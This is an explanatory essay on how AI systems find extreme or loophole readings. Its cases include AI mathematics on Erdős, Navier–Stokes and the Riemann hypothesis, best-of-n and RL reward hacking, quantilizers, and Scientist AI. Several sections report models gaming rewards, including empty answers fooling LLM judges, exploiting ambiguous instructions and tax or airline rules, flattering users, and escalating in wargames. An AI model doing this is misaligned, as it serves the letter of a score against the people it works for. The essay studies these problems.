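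The corrected question allows the graph only ℵ₁ points, and no graph of that size built in this way can have the necessary chromatic number. The listed wording left the number of points free, and the answer depends on making it enormous. This resembles Russell's account of optimizers setting unconstrained variables to extreme values, except that the extreme value here is a size of infinity. Erdős and two colleagues had already published essentially the same construction in 1982, which is presumably why they limited the number of points when they posed the question correctly in the same paper.

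### Misreading or loophole

The 50 answers alone can't show whether Aletheia misunderstood the questions or looked for easy ways to satisfy their wording, because both can produce the same proof. Feng and colleagues' explanation supports misunderstanding in most cases, because Aletheia lacked the definitions it needed. In problem 75, Aletheia answered the question as listed and had no reason to suspect a missing condition.

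A third possibility, which requires neither confusion nor cunning, is that correct answers are more likely when the agent happens to choose an easy reading. Suppose that 100 problems each have two readings, one intended and hard, the other unintended and easy, and that the agent chooses between them by tossing a coin. If it can solve 80 percent of the easy versions and 2 percent of the hard ones, it will on average return 40 correct answers to easy versions and one to a hard version. The agent has no preference for easy readings, but the graders throw out wrong answers, so nearly all the remaining answers address the unintended reading. The effect should be strongest on lists like this one, because problems that have stayed open for decades tend to be hard when read as intended.

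This is close to edge instantiation, with correctness as the objective. The checker and the graders select answers by discarding failures. AlphaEvolve's verifiers similarly kept programs that exploited the verifiers, whatever the language model that wrote those programs was trying to do.

A direct test would be to run the same problems again with the definitions supplied. If Aletheia had misread them, most of the trivial answers should disappear, whereas a system hunting for loopholes would often find another one in the revised wording. The reasoning logs might also show whether the agent had considered the harder reading and dropped it, although the team had trouble telling from them whether the model had rediscovered the 1982 construction or absorbed it in training. To fix the flawed problems, the team proposes revised statements.

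### What a Lean proof guarantees

People often suggest formal proof as the cure for unreliable AI mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians for this kind of checking. A person or an AI writes the statement and the proof in Lean's language, and a core component called the kernel checks the logic. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, supplies nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions to build on.

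Until recently, formal proofs took enormous labor. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

Such a proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, so requiring one would have eliminated Aletheia's 137 flawed answers, but not the 50. Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, and only a person can decide whether that statement expresses the intended question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean's natural numbers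 include zero. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful, but it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI asked to prove or disprove it could correctly disprove it in one line.

A mathematician who knows Lean would catch this at a glance. But Mathlib still lacks many advanced definitions, and a formal statement that needs them can be very long. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list.

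Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a definition were wrong, some group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. This is a good argument against errors that make a statement false, but a weak one against errors that make it easier to prove, which are the kind that Aletheia ran into.

A formal proof sometimes covers less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 formalized results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers who see "checked in Lean" and look no further may assume the main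 theorem was checked.

### Fixing the statement first

Later efforts have put more work into the statement before giving it to an AI. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI with 68 formal conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from the 652 problems still open on his site. Fifty of the formal statements came from Google DeepMind's public library. Software wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. Where Erdős's wording allowed several readings, Bloom picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

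A program called Comparator then enforces the choice. It keeps a trusted copy of the statement and accepts a proof only if the theorem proved is identical to that copy, every definition the statement depends on is unchanged, and the proof uses no assumptions beyond Lean's standard three. Without the second condition, a submission could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. The AI works in a separate container and passes on only its source code, so tampering with its own copy of Lean would not help it.

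An earlier project was less selective. A team led by Tsoukalas ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in the public library and settled nine, which came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. One of the others depended on the meaning of "density", the share of the whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share never settles as you count higher, so mathematicians can instead use the highest or the lowest level it keeps returning to. The agent disproved the claim for a share that settles and proved it for the highest level. The version with the lowest level is still open. The formal statements specified which reading they used, so it was clear what the agent had proved.

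On the stricter benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures with one attempt and $300 for each, and four other models resolved none. With more attempts and bigger budgets, Astra's total rose to five. One of these, from 1931, concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of members has a different total. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set with *n* numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In this example it is half, and the best known constructions had reached 22 percent. Astra proved that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. The answer depends on extreme sets, which is appropriate here because the question asked whether such sets exist.

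### Navier–Stokes with and without a push

The strongest AI systems of 2026 ran into the same difficulty on a much more famous question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite at some point. On September 8, OpenAI announced that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging almost 5 million messages, and another model translated it into Lean in another 17 hours.

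The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official wording in 2000. The institute's copy of his *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* lets solvers prove any one of four statements.

| Option | Claim to prove | Where the fluid is | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every smooth start leads to smooth flow forever | All of space | None |
| B | Same as A | A pattern that repeats in space | None |
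| C | Some smooth start and force lead to breakdown | All of space | Any smooth force that fades with distance and time |
| D | Same as C | A pattern that repeats in space | Any smooth force that fades with time |

OpenAI proved that breakdown can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid in addition to its own pressure and friction. Option C allows such a force and option A doesn't, so both could be true, and proving C leaves open whether breakdown can occur without one.

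Fefferman wrote that the four options were meant to "give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem", so the force was in the question on purpose. Most experts, however, had been thinking about the version without it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called the force a loophole that the AI had exploited, and reported the mathematician Luis Silvestre's view that the prize question was closed but the more important one remained open. Days earlier, three other mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method could never work without a force. Howlett described the force it needs as unlike anything that occurs in nature. The official wording restricts how smooth the force is and how it fades, but does not require it to resemble anything in nature.

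Other mathematicians saw less of a mismatch. Diego Córdoba, who had spent years developing the approach OpenAI's agents used with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Howlett that every known fluid is under some outside force, so including one "makes complete sense". Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as apparently settled and did not distinguish between the two versions.

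Calling this a "loophole" also gives the AI more credit, or blame, than it deserves. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been working toward breakdown with a smooth force before OpenAI started, and that option had been in print for 26 years. So it was a known alternative, unlike Dantzig's vinegar, and readers could see from the announcement and the Lean file which alternative the agents had proved.

The argument over which version mattered soon ended. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a result that needs no outside force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it stronger than OpenAI's. A force of zero counts as a smooth force, so breakdown in all of space without an outside force would satisfy option C as well as rule out option A.

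### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from one simple, well-understood family. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

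Alpöge published no paper. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released 17 million lines of Lean instead. Nobody can review that by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified both the statement and the proof after checking four things:

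1. The statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

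The checkers worked on an inert export, a list of logical steps that can't run any code hidden in the original files. This precaution guards against possibly hostile AI output and takes very little effort.

The first check was possible because people had settled the wording before there was a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier. The hypothesis is also easier to pin down than many of Erdős's problems because it has one accepted meaning, which number theorists have used for generations. Torres describes Alpöge's claim as covering the generalized hypothesis, which extends to a wider family of functions, while the communities' certificate is for the original.

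The check doesn't limit a proof's length or require it to be clear, and this one is very long and very hard to follow. Mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. People can improve such proofs afterwards. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. Pruning 17 million lines is a much bigger job, but the proof is already correct.

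In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky both leaned toward the forecast that fairly safe systems could do mathematics. Ngo guessed that the argument that plans are dangerous fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and this result supports him. The answer was a file that states a fact and proves it, so accepting it required no trust in Claude. A plan to cure cancer has effects beyond the ones its readers asked about, and no proof checker can check those.

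The result gives much less support to Yudkowsky's idea that hard theorems would be easier to reach without building an agent. The proof came from a general-purpose model that an expert had guided for months, and the September proof came from thousands of autonomous agents. Neither company built a narrow theorem prover. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, though it improved a bound on how many of the zeros lie on the critical line. Three months later the hypothesis was proved, and Williams asked whether that was a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The worry is reasonable because the model's abilities extend well beyond mathematics, and the Lean checkers verify only the proof.

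## Language models asked for a plan: typical answers or extreme ones

Most people who consult a language model want something that no proof checker can verify, such as a weekly meal plan, a cheap trip or business advice. The model usually writes one answer without comparing it with others, which is a reason to expect an ordinary one. Extreme answers become more likely when developers train the model to get high scores, or when a program asks the same question many times and keeps the answer that scores best.

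### Why a single answer is usually ordinary

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next piece of text and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. If only one in a million of the meal plans a model writes relies on gallons of vinegar, a single request is very unlikely to produce such a plan, however well it would score for fullness. Dantzig's program chose vinegar because vinegar had the highest score, and it would have chosen vinegar on every run.

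Meal plans from language models have a different kind of fault. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* found that the plans contained too little energy and Gemini's were also short of vitamins. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* compares weight-loss plans from three chatbots, which were generally of acceptable quality but missed their calorie targets. An adviser who knew what a normal menu looks like but never added up the totals would make the same mistakes. These mistakes are hard to spot by reading the menu, as was the missing copper in the updated version of Stigler's diet.

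In an online discussion of edge instantiation, one researcher argued that current language models don't really have the problem, plausibly because so much in them favors normal answers. The researcher doubted that this would stay true of a model creative enough to find plans that people wouldn't normally think of. Another participant replied with examples from the video game Minecraft. When someone asked Claude Sonnet to collect wood, it took the wood from a person's house. When someone asked it to protect a player, it kept building walls around them, so the player was safe but could hardly move.

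The first researcher suspected that Claude took wood from the house because it couldn't see enough of its surroundings to recognize the house. If so, it misunderstood the situation, and better information would fix the problem. Better information wouldn't stop a model that recognized the house and used a loophole, taking the wood because the request didn't forbid it, even though the house would look the same afterwards.

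### Picking the best of many answers

In best-of-*n* sampling, a program asks a model for *n* answers, scores each one and returns the highest scorer. The scores often come from a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The method therefore searches for the maximum score among randomly drawn answers.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is extreme and always gets the top score. The chance that *n* answers include no extreme one is 0.999ⁿ, so the program returns an extreme answer with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. To see the effect on quality, suppose also that the other answers have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, that the scorer rates them correctly, and that the extreme answer is worth nothing.

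| Answers sampled | Chance of returning an extreme answer | Average true worth of the answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | about 0 |

The scorer is wrong about only one answer in 1,000, and a modest amount of selection nearly doubles the quality. Quality peaks at 31 samples. After that, more sampling mostly gives the bad answer more chances to appear. If the extreme answer were harmful instead of useless, the peak would come earlier.

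Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. They prove that under fairly general conditions, as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of answers can therefore find the turning point and stop there. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen compares edge instantiation with overfitting, in which a model fits its training data in a strange way that fails on new data, and he expects some of the same remedies to help. Scoring each answer with several models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

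Best-of-*n* sampling can return only answers that the model sometimes writes. If the extreme answer came up once in a billion samples, best-of-10,000 would return it about once in 100,000 requests.

### Training that makes a rare answer common

Reinforcement learning can overcome this limit. The model answers many questions, a judge scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A rare answer that scores well can become common, much as AlphaEvolve used its best programs as material for the next round.

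In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which rare answers take over during training. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer was right. Some judges of this kind accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In 12 of the 36 main runs, an empty answer took over. The first to do so was always the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that answer in only six of the 12 runs.

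These results give some support to the view that language models naturally give ordinary answers. Before any extra training, the model gave empty answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples, and none took over in the three runs where Lyu and colleagues left this rate alone. In the other runs, they had planted examples in earlier training, and an answer took over only after the judge had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times. At the natural rate, even a judge that accepted every empty answer would have to grade about two million answers to give 234 rewards. Each run had fewer than 77,000 answers, though longer training could reach two million.

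Takeovers also happened only on problems that the model usually got wrong. On those problems, an empty answer that the judge accepted was often the only answer in its group to earn any reward. This is worrying for planning, because people most need a capable planner for problems that they and ordinary software usually fail to solve.

When a model that only writes text is trained on a flawed score, the results are often hard to notice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists excessive length, flattering agreement with the user and made-up reasoning. A reader may not recognize any of these as extreme, and flattery may make the reader less inclined to look for problems.

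### Quantilizers: selecting less hard

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, proposed a compromise between copying people and maximizing a score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a system called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top 10 percent. With *q* = 1, it imitates people, and as *q* shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to things people might do.

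The point of this design is a bound on harm. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer never picks an action below the cutoff, so *Q*(*a*) is zero there. The actions above the cutoff have a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. Either way,

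*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

If *h*(*a*) is the harm that action *a* does, and harm is never negative, then multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *h*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The expected harm of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is therefore at most ten times that of the people whose actions it samples, even if the score ignores harm. If one action in 1,000 is extreme and has the top score, this quantilizer picks it 1 percent of the time, whereas a maximizer always picks it.

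Best-of-*n* has a similar bound. Each of the *n* samples has probability *D*(*a*) of being *a*, so the chance of selecting *a* is at most *n* × *D*(*a*). Sampling 16 answers from a trusted model and keeping the best can therefore multiply expected harm by at most 16, so mild selection from a model that mostly writes sensible plans is fairly safe.

The bound is much weaker for hard tasks. If only one in a million plans on Wentworth's list of plans to cure cancer would work, *q* must be around one in a million for the quantilizer to usually pick one that works. The expected harm could then be up to a million times that of a typical plan. An online post, *when to use quantilization*, accordingly limits the method to tasks where beating a human demonstrator by some small factor is enough.

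Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With *q* = 0.1 at every step, each step can make a given action up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the trusted distribution, and a language model trained heavily with reinforcement learning on a flawed score is a poor substitute for a record of what sensible people do.

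*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a subtler limit. The quantilizer's bound assumes that the part of an action's value missing from the score is never a large benefit. Suppose the score ignores 100 units of good done by half of people's actions and 100 units of harm done by the other half. The average hidden harm is zero, but if the harmful actions score higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks only those. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

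Carey then tested the idea on three simulated games. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but its score counted how far it leaned forward. The maximizer leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than maximizers by the true measure in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only with *q* = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than a system that just copied the human players.

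### One gold ring

The bounds show how much selection could distort a model's answers. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested whether 14 models from 2024 and early 2025 would choose an extreme reading on their own initiative when they had a reason to.

In one experiment, the prompt gave the model between 10 and 10,000 of some object, such as gold rings, and instructed it to keep as many as possible but give them away on request. A user then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash also gave one, even when it had 10,000. Most of the other models gave more than one, and usually gave more when they had more.

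To check whether the models had misunderstood "some", Choi and colleagues asked them separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the 14, including Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini, answered correctly every time. In one explanation, Llama wrote that it would interpret "some" as the smallest possible quantity to keep more pencils. Choi and colleagues point out that such explanations may not show how a model reached its answer, but the explanations and the separate check together make misunderstanding an unlikely cause.

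A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C" without a comma, which can be grouped in two ways. In a card game, a card earned 10 points if it was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. Claude-3.7-Sonnet drew a black, heart-shaped card with an H. It first concluded that the card was worth 10 points, then recalled that it had to maximize its points and argued for the grouping worth 90. In a second scenario, models had to calculate a client's tax bill under similarly ambiguous laws. When the rules were unambiguous, these larger models followed them in more than 90 percent of cases.

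| Model | Card-game score (50 = no advantage, 100 = always the better reading) | Said the opponent wanted it to score less | Tax paid (50 = no advantage, 0 = always the lower rate) | Said the government wanted the higher tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 70 | 100% | 39 | 38% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 60 | 100% | 43 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 100% | 44 | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 54 | 100% | 31 | 4% |
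| Llama-3.1-70B | 51 | 100% | 42 | 7% |

In the card game, the models correctly identified what the other side wanted, and Claude still took the favorable reading fairly often. The tax results are harder to interpret. Qwen paid the least tax of any model, but it almost always predicted that the government would prefer the lower payment. Some models reasoned that high rates encourage tax avoidance or make the economy less productive. A model that expects the government to prefer less tax, odd as that view is, isn't knowingly exploiting a loophole at the government's expense.

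The question format also affected the results. Models trained to imitate the long written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 generally handed over several objects in the first experiment, but they sometimes chose the loophole in multiple-choice stories, such as one in which a boss asks an employee to put "some paper" in the printer.

These experiments show that language models can find an extreme reading of a request and use it, but every prompt gave them a reason to. The model was told to keep as many rings as possible, and giving away just one follows that instruction. A human employee told the same thing might also give away one. Someone who asks an assistant for a meal plan doesn't normally give it a goal that conflicts with the request, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary advice.

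### Plans that comply with the rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a planning tool. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations as they stood before officials closed known loopholes. A language model read the rules and a list of what earned or lost points, then wrote a plan. A second model identified the actions in the plan and scored them. The prompt did not tell the planner to look for loopholes.

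In one system, a traveler earned one point for each dollar saved on an airline ticket and 50 points for arriving safely. The plan was to use hidden-city tickets, in which the traveler books a flight to a farther city because it is cheaper and gets off at the connection. The traveler would carry only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final city, and would keep frequent-flyer accounts separate from these bookings. The plan conflicted with nine of the ten rules that had been removed from the simulation.

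Across the 32 historical systems, plans that the model wrote in a single large batch before reinforcement learning used 54 percent of the known loopholes. Reinforcement learning raised this to 61 percent. These figures count a loophole if any plan in the collection used it, so they don't measure how likely a user who asks once is to receive such a plan. Still, the 54 percent figure suggests that the model had already learned many of these tricks from people. Hidden-city ticketing, for example, is extreme from the airline's point of view but common advice among bargain hunters, so a model that writes typical text will sometimes recommend loopholes like it.

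Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, Liu and colleagues added a rule against it. They continued for 100 rounds in five systems. The best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Some later plans relied on the same trick while obeying the wording of the new rule, which is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes it had found through training. It reliably caught exploits that raised an obvious legal or ethical issue but did much worse when the problem lay in procedure or in how several rules interacted. Liu and colleagues did not test review by human experts. A traveler would probably understand the airline plan fully and like it because, as with Dantzig's airport, the plan mostly harms someone other than the person approving it, in this case the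 airline.

### Extreme advice without a search

Some extreme recommendations have little to do with selection by score. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews wargames in which language models played the leaders of countries. In one set of games among invented nations, most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

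A program searching for the highest-scoring plan would return the same plan in either language, as long as the goal stayed the same. The change suggests that the recommendation depended on which text was likely to follow a particular prompt. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple changes to the prompt or sampling randomness greatly affected how far models escalated. Results were calmer in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), where models roughly approximated human players' choices and stressed de-escalation and cooperation in their explanations, though Qwen and Grok departed from the human choices more than Gemini and Claude did.

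An official can recognize a proposed nuclear strike as extreme without special training. But an official who asks a model only once will not learn that a differently worded question might have produced the opposite advice. Asking several times in different words would show how much the advice depends on the wording, a check that nobody needed with Dantzig's program.

### The newest models

The evidence on loopholes doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Choi and colleagues used older models, and Liu and colleagues tested only open ones. In the ring experiment, larger Qwen models tended to give away fewer objects. In that experiment and the card game, larger models were generally better at saying what the other side wanted, but in the tax scenario the largest Llama and Qwen models gave the expected answer less often than the smaller models in their families. Newer models will probably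 misread simple requests less often. It is less clear whether they will exploit those requests more, because that also depends on how hard developers select and how good the scoring is.

Scoring has improved in at least one case. Lyu and colleagues found that one of the judges they audited, Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 kinds of empty answer. Tests of the planners themselves are more scattered. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) lists separate efforts to measure cheating by coding agents, unpredictable behavior by customer-support agents, and the use of forbidden tools under pressure, and describes them as not yet connected.

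## Scientist AI and MONA: two designs that limit selection by outcome

In 2025 two research groups proposed changing how an AI system selects its answers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, without recommending anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind kept the recommendations but rewarded the system for steps that an overseer expects to work out, regardless of the actual results. Both proposals restrict outcome optimization itself, whereas Dantzig and the radiotherapy planners mostly corrected the score being optimized.

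### A system that only estimates

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories that would explain the available observations, written as statements about causes and effects. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives an example in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the output is 0.05.

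The system is supposed to weigh theories in the Bayesian way, so a theory gains weight if it predicts the data well and loses half its weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but the second is three bits longer and so gets an eighth of the first's weight. If the first gives an action a 10 percent chance of causing harm and the second gives it 90 percent, the combined estimate is about 19 percent. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would ignore the second estimate and report 10 percent.

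The training data also differ from a language model's. If someone writes on a web page that a drug is safe, the system records as fact only that they wrote it. Whether the drug is safe remains an open question, which the system judges using the rest of the data. This is meant to stop the system from imitating people, including their goals and lies.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to generate and test hypotheses. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action would do harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Researchers could also use it to help find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely.

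### Why it should have no goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities, and tries to prevent goals from forming. They give several reasons to expect this to work:

- Given the data and the prior weights, each consistent question has one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects.
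- Training compares the system's estimates with a fixed body of data and never rewards it for what happens after someone reads an answer.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot pursue a plan from one to the next.
- A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down. Ten extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024.

The second reason matters because rewarding accuracy can be dangerous. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict the result, and who can predict a defeat and then play badly. A system rewarded for forecasts that came true could likewise learn to act to make them come true, if it had any influence over events.

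The first reason holds exactly only for a perfectly trained system, which no real system will be. The others are more robust, but all four concern the system's own aims. A system with no aims can still give an absurd answer, as Dantzig's diet program did when its top answer was vinegar.

### Putting the search back

Scientist AI could serve as the function that predicts what each action would lead to in the program that Karnofsky sketched in 2011. Suppose a user writes a short loop that lists 10,000 routes to the airport, asks Scientist AI for the probability that a driver on each one will arrive within 32 minutes, and keeps the route with the highest probability. Every answer may be honest and accurate, but the loop will still choose the lane past the school, because the selection by outcome now happens in the user's code instead of in the AI.

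Bengio and colleagues write that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or not, by repeatedly asking what would achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. They also concede that when someone asks for action plans, "sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization". They offer several safeguards.

One is the system's treatment of uncertainty. A planner that searches against an overconfident model of the world will find "false treasures", plans that succeed only in the model. Averaging over many theories should make these rarer. But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that after any finite amount of training, the system may still be overconfident on some unusual questions. Their accuracy argument covers the questions that people typically ask, and a search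 through thousands of plans is likely to reach unusual ones. Better estimates also remove only plans that wouldn't work, so they wouldn't rule out the lane past the school, which does work.

Another safeguard is to ask the system about a world in which nobody would see its answer. This prevents self-fulfilling forecasts, but the lane would still be the fastest route.

The guardrail is more promising. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would raise the chance of a harm its designers have named. LawZero describes a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, but also a 30 percent chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer. This could have helped in Wentworth's story of the fusion generator, where nobody thought to ask about bombs, because the guardrail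 would check for weapons every time, provided that the designers had put them on the list.

Someone still has to write the list of harms. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and nothing in training optimizes against it. That is a fair answer for the predictor alone, but attaching the loop does add optimization against the definition. The loop ranks the plans that pass the guardrail, so it will tend to return one whose harm the designers didn't name or the guardrail underestimates. The nearest unblocked strategy problem therefore remains, though the list of forbidden things is much better.

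The guardrail also judges one release at a time, and each of the loop's 10,000 questions may look harmless. The 2026 paper notes that many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk, and leaves it to the deployer to show that the total risk is acceptable. The guardrail may consider earlier questions, which would make a crude loop easier to spot.

Finally, the 2026 paper requires any selection outside the predictor to use explicit criteria that people can audit. An auditor could then read the loop and see that it counts only minutes. This is an improvement over a goal hidden in a neural network, but Dantzig's measure of fullness was explicit too, and he discovered its flaw only when he read the menu. The paper lists only measures of accuracy and predicted harm as acceptable criteria. It leaves richer systems that would choose actions to achieve a goal to future work.

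The 2025 paper does describe a gentler kind of search, for choosing scientific experiments. A generator would propose experiments at random, giving higher probability to those likely to teach scientists more. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary experiments each score 1 and one extreme experiment scores 10. A maximizer always picks the extreme one. A generator that samples in proportion to the score picks it about 1 percent of the time. This protection weakens as the extreme experiment's score rises, and at a score of 1,000 the generator would pick it half the time. A quantilizer's chance of picking an extreme option has a fixed limit, however high the option scores. Bengio and colleagues would put a guardrail on the generator as well.

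None of these safeguards stops a determined user from building a planner, and Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures must be combined with security, laws and treaties.

### What LawZero has published

By late 2026 LawZero's main result was the 2026 paper, a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The paper defines a dangerous predictor as one that would raise the risk of a named harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. Its bound is

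chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

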